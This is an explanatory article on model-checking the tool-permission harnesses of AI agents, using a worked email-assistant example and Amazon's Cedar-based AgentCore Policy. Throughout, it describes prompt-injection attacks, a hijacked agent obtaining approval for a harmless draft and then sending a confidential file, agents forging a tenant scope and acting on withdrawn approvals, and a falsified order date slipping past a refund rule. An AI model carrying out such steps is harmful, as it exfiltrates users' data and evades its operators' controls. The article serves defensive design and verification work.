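# Labelled transition systems for AI agents' tool permissions: what model checking can and cannot guarantee

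## Transition systems, reduction rules and the agent loop

An AI agent is a language model together with ordinary software, called the harness, that receives the model's tool calls and executes or refuses them. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as one that refunds an order or deploys a release. A permission policy is the set of rules that determine which calls the harness executes, with which arguments and in which circumstances.

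A harness is a program with written rules, so the methods that computer scientists developed for network protocols and parallel programs apply to it. One of the oldest describes a system as a labelled transition system (LTS), a set of states joined by named steps. A program called a model checker can then search for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. If the search is complete and finds none, the result is a proof about the system as described. What that proof is worth for an agent in operation depends on how closely the description fits, and on what it assumes about the language model, whose states nobody can list. (The field uses "model" in two senses. A language model produces text; a formal model is the description that the checker searches.)

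### The agent loop

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes the agent loop in unusual detail. A simpler harness makes fewer checks but keeps the same order.

1. The language model reads its context: the user's request, earlier results and refusals, and any documents, web pages or messages the agent has fetched.
2. It produces text that proposes a tool call.
3. The harness parses the text into an action it knows, or finds none. It checks the arguments, for example against a list of allowed values, then whether the action is possible in the current state, then whether the policy permits it there.
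4. If every check passes, the harness executes the call and updates its record of the state. If one fails, the harness returns an error and nothing outside changes.
5. The result or the error joins the context, and the language model may propose again.

Before step 3 there is only text. This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data the language model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Gu and Zhu's example is an agent that patches software, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human approval and deploys the release. An attacker hides an instruction to deploy at once in an issue description. A standing instruction such as "never deploy without approval" is in the same context as the attacker's, and the model may follow either one. In the harness, the same rule is a condition in step 3. The harness checks it against the proposed action and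 its own record of the state, so the wording of the proposal makes no difference.

### States, labels and traces

An LTS has four parts: a set S of states, a set S₀ of initial states within S, a set L of labels, and a transition relation, which is a set of triples (s, a, s′) where s and s′ are states and a is a label. A triple, usually written s —a→ s′, means that the system can move from s to s′ by a step labelled a. The same state and label may lead to several next states, which is how an LTS represents an outcome that nobody controls, such as whether a test passes. The sets may be infinite.

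The approval rule of the release agent fits into two states, *none* and *approved*, with *none* as the initial state:

- *none* —approve→ *approved*
- *approved* —deploy→ *none*

The step "deploy" has a guard, a condition that must hold in the current state for the step to be possible. Here the condition is that there is an approval no deployment has used yet. A trace is the sequence of labels that one run produces. This system can produce the trace "approve, deploy, approve, deploy" but not "approve, deploy, deploy". If the second arrow led from *approved* back to *approved*, the approval would be a flag that the harness reads without using it up, and "approve, deploy, deploy" would also be a trace. Gu and Zhu build their harness around this difference because an attacker who replays an old approval relies on it still being valid after use.

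The idea goes back to Keller's *Formal Verification of Parallel Programs* (1976). Keller wanted to prove properties of programs in which several processes run at once, and his abstract model treats the position of each process in its code and the contents of its data as one kind of state. Labels gained another use in Robin Milner's process calculi, beginning around 1980 with the Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), in which a label names an interaction that a process offers to its environment.

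### From reduction rules to labelled steps

Nobody writes out the transition relation of a real harness triple by triple. It comes from rules. A reduction semantics is a set of rules that define a program's behaviour by rewriting it one small step at a time. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, gives the central rule for a version of CCS in which processes exchange values. With the names changed to suit an agent, it reads:

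```
send(c).M  |  receive(x).H
      →  M  |  H[c/x]
```

The bar means that two processes run side by side. The left one sends the call c and continues as M. The right one waits for a call, names it x, and continues as H with c in place of x. The arrow has no label because the step involves nothing outside the pair.

Without the sender, the harness `receive(x).H` cannot reduce at all, although it plainly has a behaviour: it will accept whatever call arrives. The labelled version of the semantics records this by giving the harness one step for every possible call c:

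```
receive(x).H  —receive c→  H[c/x]
```

Amadio's smallest example shows how reductions relate to an LTS. A process has two halves, one ready to do *a* and the other ready to do its counterpart *ā*. Its only reduction is the interaction between the two halves. Its LTS includes this interaction as a step labelled τ, the label for internal steps, and also includes the steps in which each half interacts with an outside partner, in either order. Amadio shows that τ steps and reductions agree, up to rearrangements that do not affect behaviour. The other labels represent interactions with the environment, which are the only way the environment can influence a process in CCS. The LTS of a harness alone therefore covers its possible interactions with any partner.

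### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can refute it. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. Attie (2008), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, gives the example of a database. "The database never returns a wrong answer" is a safety property, because nothing later in the run can undo a wrong answer. "The database eventually answers every query" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a trace of eleven steps can refute "every query gets an answer within ten steps".

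Temporal logic is a formal language for claims about order in time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates a formula on one run at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL) evaluates it at a state, from which possible futures branch, and its letter A means "on every path from here". Three CTL forms are enough for most permission rules:

- **AG p**, "always p": on every path, p holds in every state.
- **AF p**, "eventually p": every path reaches a state in which p holds.
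- **A[p U q]**, "p until q": every path reaches a state in which q holds, and p holds in every state before it.

LTL uses G, F and U for the same ideas on a single run. The tutorial *An introduction to model checking* includes a liveness requirement that a lift eventually serves every request. This requirement puts an "eventually" inside an "always", and its CTL counterpart is AG(requested → AF served).

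These formulas describe facts in states, whereas tool calls are labels on steps, so a modeller adds facts such as "deployed" to record which calls have happened. The approval rule might then become A[¬deployed U approved]. This formula bans deployment before approval and also requires that an approval arrives on every path. It is therefore false if the human never approves and the agent never deploys, even though nothing has gone wrong. To express only the ban, the modeller needs "weak until", which also accepts paths on which q never comes and p holds forever. With facts like these for p and q, the weak form is a safety property, unlike A[p U q].

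### Searching the reachable states

To test AG p, a model checker starts from the initial states and keeps a list of states still to examine. It takes a state from the list, computes every step out of it, and adds any new states to the list. If it finds a state in which p is false, it stops and returns the path to that state, called the counterexample. If the list becomes empty first, the checker has visited every reachable state and proved AG p. Suppose the state in the faulty version of the approval gate also includes the number of approvals minus the number of deployments, and p is the condition that this number is at least zero. The sequence "approve, deploy, deploy" changes the number to 1, then 0, then −1, so the checker returns those three steps.

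To check AF p, the checker looks for a path on which p is never true and which either reaches a dead end or enters a cycle. The search terminates if the number of states is finite, but that number can grow very fast as the state records more facts.

Enumeration is not the only way to a proof. Keller's paper already contains an induction principle for transition systems, together with the observation that some correctness conditions need no list of all control states. Gu and Zhu prove their approval rule in this spirit. They keep the harness's state in a Petri net, a formalism in which resources are marks that lie in places and actions add or remove them. Each approval adds one mark to a place, and each execution removes one. So at any moment

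marks now = marks at the start + approvals − executions,

and the number of marks cannot be negative. With no marks at the start, executions never outnumber approvals, however many of either there are. A finite automaton could enforce this rule only up to a bound fixed in advance.

### Simpler models and what carries over

The full state of a deployed agent includes every file, credential and message it can reach, and much of it is unknown to whoever writes the formal model. The checker therefore has to work on a simpler model, usually an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more.

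Simulation is the standard way to show that a model has this character. A simulation is a relation R between real states and model states that relates each initial state of the real system to some initial state of the model. Also, whenever R relates x to m and the real system can take a step x —a→ x′, the model must have a step m —a→ m′ such that R relates x′ to m′. By induction, the model can match any finite run of the real system label for label. If the real system had a trace that broke a safety property, the model would have the same trace, so proving that the model has no such trace proves that the real system has none either. The lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* state that, for systems that never halt, the finite traces of one are all finite traces of another if and only if every safety property of the second also holds of the first. Simulation is sufficient but not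 necessary for this inclusion. It is convenient because, as Attie points out, it requires reasoning only about single states and finite stretches of a run, not whole infinite runs.

The model's extra behaviours can cause false alarms. If a counterexample is one of them, the real system cannot follow it, and the modeller has to make the model more precise.

"Eventually" properties do not always carry over from the model to the real system, because simulation only requires the model to match whatever steps the real system takes, and the real system may take none. For example, every long enough run of the two-state approval gate contains a deployment, so "eventually a deployment" is true of the gate. But the gate also simulates a system that stays idle forever and so never deploys anything. If the model ignores internal steps, the real system can even reason and draft forever while the model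 stays in the same state. Proofs of liveness usually assume that only certain runs count, such as those in which every message sent eventually arrives. Ordinary simulation does not guarantee that runs that count in one system correspond to runs that count in the other, so Attie adds conditions that do. "Eventually" properties do carry over if the real system never halts, the model matches it step for step, and the proof needs no assumption about which runs count. An agent is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, since its language model may stop issuing requests.

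Gu and Zhu approach the same problem from the practical side. A harness that refuses every call is perfectly safe but may never finish a task, so they add a separate requirement that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to an end, which may be a completed task, an abstention or a handover to a human. This guarantees that such a continuation exists, but not that the agent will follow it.

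### A language model that may propose any call

The language model must also be modelled, but it has far too many internal states to enumerate, and no written rules determine what it will propose. The modeller therefore over-approximates it as crudely as possible, replacing it with a component that has a single state and, for every possible tool call, a step back to that state. This component can match any proposal that any language model makes in any context, so at the boundary where proposals reach the harness it simulates every language model, including one that an attacker has hijacked. If a checker proves a safety property for this component and the harness together, the property holds whichever language model the operator installs, and it still holds after retraining. Arguments can still take an unlimited number of values, so the modeller sorts them into finitely many classes. In Gu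 and Zhu's net, for instance, an email may enter only as its class, without its text.

Recent security work on agents makes the same assumption in different terms. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) give the adversary complete control of the agent's behaviour and require the security goal to hold anyway. In their view, measuring how often injection succeeds adds nothing to such a guarantee, because the defence already holds when the agent is totally compromised. In the threat model of *CONTINUITY* (2026), the adversary can make the planning model emit arbitrary operations, arguments, destinations and retries. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) ranks its attackers by strength, and the strongest is a model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every variant in a library of attacks. This is a severe test, but the library is still only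 a sample of the full set of behaviours that the one-state component includes.

Under this assumption, a rule that holds only because the language model makes sensible choices cannot be proved, since the one-state component can break it. For example, if the policy permits two recipients and only one is right, no proof of this kind can show that the agent picks the right one. The assumption limits liveness proofs more, because the component may propose the same forbidden call forever, and so a proof that a task eventually finishes cannot rely on it.

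### Three conditions

The remaining guarantee has the form "whatever calls the language model proposes, the running system never does X". Gu and Zhu prove a theorem of this kind, using the induction along a run described above, and list the assumptions it needs. They then describe systems that each violate one assumption and reach an unsafe state. The assumptions amount to complete mediation, a formal model that covers the real behaviour, and a property that expresses what people meant.

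**Complete mediation**, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's work on computer security, means that every action passes through the checking point, with no other route to the same effect. An agent with access to a command shell might call the deployment service directly, which would make the proof about the harness irrelevant. Gu and Zhu propose sandboxing and a trusted broker that alone holds the tools' credentials. An experiment by Baig and colleagues shows how easily another route can remain open. In a service that holds data for many customers, or tenants, they removed the tenant argument from every tool so that no call could name another tenant. But the service read the tenant from a stored scope that the agent could rewrite, and in 12 of 56 trials the agent forged it and escaped the tenant restriction.

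**The formal model must cover the real behaviour.** The initial state must be correct, because a record that starts with an approval no human gave will let a deployment through. Every real step must also match the step that the harness records. In one of Gu and Zhu's cases, the code that interprets proposals maps a call that deletes the production database onto the step for deleting the staging copy, so every check passes and the production data is lost. They regard this code as the part most prone to error in practice. The model must also cover outside events, because an incident that freezes all releases has no effect if the harness receives no notice of it. The harness must handle calls and events one at a time, or two agents could both pass the check on the same approval.

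**The property must express what people meant.** If the list of forbidden states omits a leaked credential, a system can pass the check and still leak it. Baig and colleagues encountered a subtler version of this problem before they removed the tenant argument. The service correctly verified that the caller's credential covered the requested tenant, but the user was working for only one of the tenants it covered. As a result, the service served all 26 out-of-scope requests that agents made. A model checker cannot detect this kind of mistake because it only compares the model with the formula.

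Language models cannot yet be relied on to help write the formulas. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. PDDL does not describe permission rules, so the error rate for policies may be quite different.

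## An email assistant with five kinds of step

The email assistant below is a constructed example, small enough to work through by hand. It reads mail and files for a user and sends messages. Its harness remembers three yes/no facts:

- **t**: the agent has read untrusted mail.
- **s**: the agent has read a confidential file.
- **a**: the harness holds an approval from the user.

Three such facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The notation {t, s} stands for the state in which t and s hold and a does not, and { } is the initial state, in which none of them holds. Every step has one of five labels:

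| Label | What happens | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | The agent reads mail from a stranger | sets t |
| `read_file` | The agent reads a confidential file | sets s |
| `ask_yes` | The agent asks for approval and the user agrees | sets a |
| `ask_no` | The agent asks for approval and the user declines | changes nothing |
| `send` | The agent sends a message | clears a |

The agent decides when to ask the user, who chooses the answer. The formal model allows both answers in every state, just as it allows the language model to propose any call.

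The three facts are based on an industry rule of thumb, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent should not run without supervision, such as human approval, if in one session it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data and can also change things or communicate externally. Meta's example is also an email assistant, which receives a spam message with planted instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Property 1, the corresponding rule for the constructed example, is that the agent never sends while t and s hold and a does not.

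### Forty transitions, one of them bad

With no guards, all five steps are possible in all eight states, which makes 40 transitions. Every state is reachable from { } because t, s and a can each be set in one step, in any order. The checker finds that `send` is possible in {t, s} and returns the counterexample `read_mail`, `read_file`, `send`. No counterexample is shorter, because setting t and s takes two steps before `send`.

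Adding a guard that makes the harness block `send` in {t, s} fixes this. It leaves 39 transitions, and property 1 now holds whatever the language model proposes. The removed transition was a loop from {t, s} to itself, since `send` only clears a and a was already false. The same eight states are therefore reachable with and without the guard. To find the violation, a modeller has to check whether `send` is possible in {t, s}, because a list of reachable states doesn't show it.

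Meta also describes designs that need no approval because they leave out one of the three abilities. If the assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, the model has no `read_mail` step, so t never holds and property 1 is true without any guard.

The guard depends on what the agent did earlier. Hu (2025) calls such policies dynamic in *Security Property Verification by Transition Model*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. A static policy depends only on current conditions, such as who is asking, for what and at what time. Amazon's AgentCore Policy keeps no history of earlier calls, so it could not enforce this guard by itself. In the research system *APPA* (2026), a tool's rules can require that an earlier event has or has not happened.

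### An approval that came too early

The guard and property 1 are the same condition, so the check could hardly have failed. But the condition contains a mistake. The run `ask_yes`, `read_mail`, `read_file`, `send` goes through {a} and {t, a} to {t, s, a}, where the guard allows `send`, even though the user approved before the agent had read anything, including the mail that may have hijacked it. The two readings and the approval can come in six orders. In four of them, the approval comes before at least one reading, and the guard accepts all four.

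Making both reads clear a fixes this. The same run then reaches {t, s}, where the harness blocks the send. There are still 8 reachable states and 39 transitions, but a now means "the user has approved since the agent last read anything".

Property 1 holds for both the faulty version and the repaired one, so it cannot show that the repair worked. The intended rule is that, once t and s hold, the agent may send only if an approval came after every read. In the faulty version, the runs "`read_mail`, `read_file`, `ask_yes`" and "`ask_yes`, `read_mail`, `read_file`" both end in {t, s, a}. The rule allows `send` after the first run and forbids it after the second, but no condition on t, s and a in the current state can distinguish them. The order in which the facts became true does not help in general either, because once t holds, reading another malicious message does not change the state.

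So the modeller adds a fourth fact, r, meaning that the agent has read something since the last approval. Both reads set r, and `ask_yes` clears it. The intended rule is now that the agent must not `send` while t and s hold, unless a holds and r does not. The faulty version can reach 14 of the 16 combinations, because r cannot hold until the agent has read something. The checker returns a four-step violation such as the one above. In the repaired version, a and r never hold together, 11 combinations are reachable, and the rule holds in all of them. The harness does not need to store r, which exists only for the check.

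Stale approvals also occur in commercial products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen security advisories for since-fixed vulnerabilities in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an approval did not justify what the agent then did. In five of them, the approval stayed in force after something had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, a user could approve a command that runs a script, and OpenClaw would still run the script after someone had rewritten it. Clearing *a* on every read would not prevent this, because the change happens outside the agent and the harness has no step for it. The harness has to check the script itself at the moment of execution.

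Telling the language model the rule is not enough, because the model may not know that an approval has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which an approval, or a condition it depended on, changed after the agent had begun to prepare the action. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while both still held. When the agent got no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. When a notice arrived in time, the figures were 1 and 0. In a separate set of coding tasks, a release service that checked only the state of the repository published all twelve releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn without notice. A service that also checked the approval, in the same indivisible step as the publication, published none of them.

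### An approval for a different message

In the email example, `ask_no` changes nothing, so the run `ask_yes`, `ask_no`, `send` goes through in {*t*, *s*}. The approval should be gone if the user declined the message they had approved a minute earlier, but it should stand if they declined a different one. The state cannot represent this difference because *a* records only that some approval exists.

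A hijacked agent can exploit this. It shows the user a harmless draft to a colleague, gets approval, and then sends the confidential file to a stranger. Property 1 and the stricter rule with r both hold throughout. Similarly, in the other twelve of Santos-Grueiro's advisories, the product executed something that the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor showed users a command without some of its arguments. OpenClaw could get approval for a file transfer on one machine and carry it out on another. An approval rule for a security agent in *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), has a similar gap because it accepts any earlier request for approval, whatever it was for.

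To close the gap, the state must record the recipient and the text that the user approved, and the guard must compare both with the proposed call. Agent frameworks differ in how close they come to this. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, and the OpenHands toolkit executes every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. In payment law, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* similarly requires the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to.

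Checking each detail separately is not enough. Suppose the user approves a draft, approves a revised version, and then withdraws the second approval, but the agent proposes to send the revised version anyway. A check for a live approval passes because the first approval still stands, and a check that this is the version the user last saw also passes. Yet no live approval covers the revised version. Santos-Grueiro describes the same mix-up for support tickets and requires a single approval to pass every check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise requires all permissions to refer to the same exact action, and its gate uses up the permission when it lets the action through.

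Even when an approval exactly matches a message, it proves only that the user said yes to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. The share fell to 43 per cent when the prompt included the exact arguments, and to 33 per cent when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24 per cent with a display that connected the attachment to its origins, though the difference between the last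 two results could be due to chance. A model checker treats `ask_yes` as a single event, so its result is the same whether users approve requests carefully or approve everything without checking.

### Why the mail may never go out

All the rules so far are safety properties. The user presumably also wants the mail to go out at some point. If we add a fact *sent* to the model, we can write this requirement as AF sent, which means that *sent* eventually holds on every path. The checker refutes it because the language model may ask for approval forever. One counterexample is a loop that repeats `ask_no` in the initial state, even though the guard allows sending there. The agent could also read mail forever, or obtain an approval and keep asking.

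The usual remedy, to count only certain runs, is called a fairness assumption. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, compare a dozen versions. The two basic forms, applied to the five labels, are:

- **Weak fairness**: if a step is possible in every state from some point on, it eventually occurs.
- **Strong fairness**: if a step is possible again and again, it eventually occurs, even if it is impossible at times in between.

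For the faulty version, in which reads do not clear the approval, weak fairness is enough to guarantee that the agent eventually sends. `ask_yes` is always possible, so the user eventually agrees. The approval a then holds until the agent sends, so `send` stays possible and must occur. In the repaired version, the agent can repeat the loop `ask_yes`, `read_mail`, `read_file`, `ask_no` in {t, s} forever. Each approval makes `send` possible and the next read makes it impossible again, so weak fairness does not guarantee that the agent sends, but strong fairness does. The repair makes the assistant safer, but proving that it ever finishes now requires this stronger assumption.

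Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that if a system has finitely many states and every transition is subject to strong fairness, it is certain to reach a goal exactly when the goal remains reachable from every reachable state. In CTL that condition is AG EF sent, where E means "on some path". It holds here because from {t, s} the agent can get an approval and send, and from any other state it can send immediately. Gu and Zhu place the same kind of requirement on their harness. The conclusion that the email will be sent, rather than just that it can be, still depends on assuming fairness.

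For the email assistant, the fairness assumption means that a user who is asked often enough will agree, and that a language model with enough chances to send will take one. The first may be false for a good reason, such as when nobody should send the message. The second is false of a hijacked model, because an attacker can withhold a step for as long as they like. Engineers routinely assume fairness for a network connection that loses messages by accident, because there it means only that the connection does not fail forever.

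An honest but erratic model may not satisfy the assumption either. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that assuming strong fairness of transitions proves the same "eventually" properties as assuming that each possible step has a fixed positive probability in each state. But a language model's probabilities depend on its whole context, which the eight states leave out, so they can change between visits to the same state. If the chance that the model sends is one half at the first opportunity and halves at each later one, it never sends anything in about 29 per cent of runs.

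The harness can guarantee by itself that every run ends in some way. It can count steps, stop after twenty, and report that it sent no mail. This requires a counter in the state, but no assumption about the language model except that it replies, and a timeout handles the case where it doesn't.

### How eight states become quadrillions

Each additional yes/no fact doubles the number of possible states. Adding twenty facts, such as whether the user is logged in or whether the agent has opened a particular folder, multiplies the eight states by 2²⁰, to about 8.4 million. A checker that examines a million states a second needs about eight seconds for that. Adding one approval flag for each of 50 recipients instead multiplies the eight states by 2⁵⁰, to about 9 × 10¹⁵, and the same checker would need about 285 years. This growth is called state explosion. Hu notes that the number of states can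 also grow exponentially with the number of policies that apply together. If the state records the full text of each approved message, as it should after the repair above, the number of states has no limit.

**Symbolic methods** represent sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. With twenty extra facts, the single formula "t and s and not a" describes 1,048,576 states. *Symbolic model checking: 10²⁰ states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) introduced a general method of this kind. The method stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one fact at a time and share identical parts. Researchers have since checked systems with 10¹²⁰ reachable states. The size of the diagram matters more than the number of states, and for some systems the diagram also explodes in size.

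**Partial-order reduction** saves work when the order of steps makes no difference. `read_mail` and `read_file` lead from { } to {t, s} in either order, so the checker can try one order and skip the other. With twenty independent steps that each set a different flag, the possible orders pass through 1,048,576 states in total, while a single order passes through 21. The checker may skip the other states only if the property being checked does not depend on them. In the faulty version of the assistant, `ask_yes` and `read_mail` also lead to the same state in either order, but the repair makes the state depend on whether the approval came before or after the reading.

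**Abstraction** replaces the system with a simpler one, and it helps most here. We can drop facts that never influence t, s, a or the guard, which may remove all twenty extras. For the approvals, we can pick one message, with a fixed recipient and text, and let a mean that the user has approved exactly this message. Steps that concern any other message leave the state unchanged, and the simpler model always allows them. This model has eight states again, and a checker can prove almost instantly that, while t and s hold, the agent never sends the chosen message without a current approval for it. Since the harness treats all messages alike and the choice was arbitrary, the proof covers every recipient and text. It would not cover a rule that connects messages, such as a limit of three a day, because the simpler model does not track the other messages.

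The fact s is a crude abstraction. It records only that the agent has read a confidential file, not whether the message contains anything from it. Once the assistant has read one such file and one email from a stranger, it needs approval even to confirm a lunch date. Hossain and colleagues instead track which files went into each attachment. This would spare the user some approval requests, but it requires recording the origins of every file the agent writes.

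## Amazon's AgentCore Policy: proving facts about single tool calls

State explosion does not arise in a permission layer that keeps no state. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built AgentCore Policy on rules that check each tool call without reference to earlier ones, and opened it to all customers on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS has since added rules that depend on earlier calls, but its original tools for proving facts about rules do not work on these newer rules.

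The product works at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each tool call against rules in Cedar, an open-source permission language that AWS developed, and forwards or refuses the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model as an untrusted actor, much as the one-state component does. One of its rules, slightly shortened, allows refunds below 500 dollars:

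```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The principal is the user the agent acts for, the action is the tool, and `context.input` holds the call's arguments. The gateway allows a call only if at least one `permit` covers it and no `forbid` does. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

The gateway also applies the rules when an agent requests the list of tools, and it omits every tool that it would refuse whatever the arguments were. AWS argues that an agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists. A language model could still guess the name, but the gateway would refuse the call.

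### One formula for every request

A Cedar rule has no loops and changes no stored data, so a program can translate it into a logical formula whose variables stand for the parts of a request. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the conditions of the permits, and F₁, F₂ and so on those of the forbids, the gateway allows a request exactly when

(P₁ or P₂ or …) and not (F₁ or F₂ or …).

AWS's tool Cedar Analysis gives such formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The solver works on the inequalities directly instead of trying out numbers, so it can rule out every n at once by deriving a contradiction from "n is at least 100" and "n is less than 100". It can therefore handle arguments with unlimited possible values, whereas a search that lists states would first have to group those values into classes.

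AWS illustrates four checks. In one, a permit for refunds requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". The solver finds no request that satisfies the condition, so the permit can never apply.

Another permit allows a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100, or if the customer is Platinum. The solver looks for a request that the condition excludes and finds none, so the permit allows every discount.

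A conflict involves two rules. One permits refunds under 100 dollars to Gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under 500 to Gold and Platinum customers. The solver looks for a request that the permit covers and the forbid doesn't:

tier = Gold and amount < 100 and not (tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500)

No such request exists, so the permit has no effect. If the forbid stopped at 50 dollars, the solver could return a request for a 70-dollar refund, and the permit would still have an effect.

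The remaining check compares two versions of a policy. The old version permits a discount on 50 or more items unless the order includes a limited edition. The new version applies that exception only to orders of more than 200 items. The solver searches for a request that only the new version allows, and for one that only the old version allows. AWS's example of a request that only the new version allows is an order for 73 limited-edition items. The new version allows the discount on every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items and forbids nothing that the old version allowed. The tool therefore reports it as "more permissive", even though the edit added a condition.

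AWS runs these checks when customers attach rules to a gateway, and the operation fails if the analysis finds an error. It also runs some of them on rules that a language model has drafted from a plain-language description. AWS says this makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figure. The checks detect rules that look wrong regardless of what the author intended, such as a rule that applies to every request or to none. If the language model writes 5,000 where the administrator asked for 500, the rule still applies to some requests and not others, so it passes. Comparing the rule with an earlier version would reveal the change, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new limit is correct.

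### The proof and the program

The solver's results apply to Cedar as its designers defined it, but the gateway runs a Rust program. To connect the two, AWS wrote a specification of Cedar in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Its engineers proved properties of the specification, then used differential testing, running the specification and the Rust program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Because the proofs cover only the specification, confidence in the Rust program depends on these tests, which can miss an input on which the two differ.

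Leaving out loops also makes decisions fast. Application developers report that Cedar typically decides in less than a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

AWS sells the service that these accounts describe, so they are not independent evidence. But Cedar and its analysis tool are open source, so outsiders can test them. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains why NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox. One reason is that comparing two policies is a decidable problem, meaning an algorithm can always answer it.

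### What the language model can lie about

AWS's full discount rule uses information from two sources. The customer's tier comes from an identity token, a signed record that the language model cannot alter. The order quantity and product types are tool-call arguments, which the language model writes. AWS argues that the rule keeps these arguments within the allowed values even if the model produces unexpected output.

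This works for an argument that determines what the tool does. If the model asks for a refund of 400 dollars, the tool pays 400, and a limit on the number is a limit on the money. It doesn't work for an argument that merely reports a fact. Another of AWS's rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order:

```
forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
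       < context.system.now };
```

AWS concludes that the gateway will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, but the rule reads that date from the tool call (`context.input`). The formula therefore shows only that the gateway denies refunds whose *stated* order date is more than 90 days old. A hijacked language model can put yesterday's date in the call, and the refund will go through unless the refund tool looks up the order itself. The solver can't detect this because the formula doesn't represent where the date came from. The rule's author has to take the date from a source the model can't write to, such as the shop's order records.

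Rules can also depend on learned components. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes conditions that use a score from a content filter, such as a rating of how closely a text resembles a prompt attack. Given the score, the gateway's decision is determined, but no analysis of the rule can show that the score is right.

### Ten refunds of 499 dollars

A set of Cedar rules can be modelled as an LTS with a single state, where every permitted call is a step from that state back to itself. Rules that depend on the time need no extra states, because the time is part of the request. Whatever the solver proves about a single call is therefore true of every call in every run. For example, "The gateway never forwards a refund of 500 dollars or more" is a safety property that holds whatever the language model proposes.

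But a single state cannot hold a running total. An agent that issues ten refunds of 499 dollars pays out 4,990, and the gateway is right to allow each of them under the rule. To cap the total at 1,000, the state must include the amount x paid so far:

```
x  —refund(m)→  x + m      if 0 < m < 500 and x + m ≤ 1000
```

Starting from 0, two refunds of 499 bring the total to 499 and then 998. A third would bring it to 1,497, so the guard blocks that refund. In whole dollars, the total can take only 1,001 values, and a model checker could visit all of them almost instantly.

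A solver could also prove the cap without listing any totals. It would check that the initial total is at most 1,000, and that no permitted refund takes a total of at most 1,000 above 1,000. Gu and Zhu use this kind of induction for approvals. Solvers can therefore prove facts about sequences of calls, but to do so they need a description of how each call changes the state, which Cedar cannot express.

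The condition 0 < m is easy to forget. AWS's refund rule requires only that the amount be less than 500, so it permits a refund of −900. Suppose the harness adds that refund to its total and the payment service then rejects it. The recorded total falls by 900 although no money has come back, so the harness will allow another 900 in refunds. Single-call analysis is good at finding this sort of mistake, if someone thinks to ask the solver for a permitted refund with a negative amount.

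In the NIST guide, Hu models permission rules as transition systems. For a static policy, the automaton starts in a "deny" state and moves to "grant" when a request meets the conditions. One of Hu's dynamic policies allows a third access only after a second, and the second only after a first. Another allows access to an object only once a counter has passed a given number, and the refund cap is a counting rule of this kind. A model checker can test such automata against LTL or CTL formulas before the policy takes effect. Hu also warns that when policies are combined, a request may be both accepted and denied, or neither. Cedar avoids both outcomes because it denies by default and a forbid always overrides a permit.

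### Supplying the history from outside

Cedar can still enforce the cap if another program keeps a running total. That program includes the amount refunded so far in each request as a context field, and a rule refuses any refund that would bring the total above 1,000. The rule again depends only on a single request, so the solver can analyse it. But the guarantee holds only if the total is correct, which Cedar cannot check.

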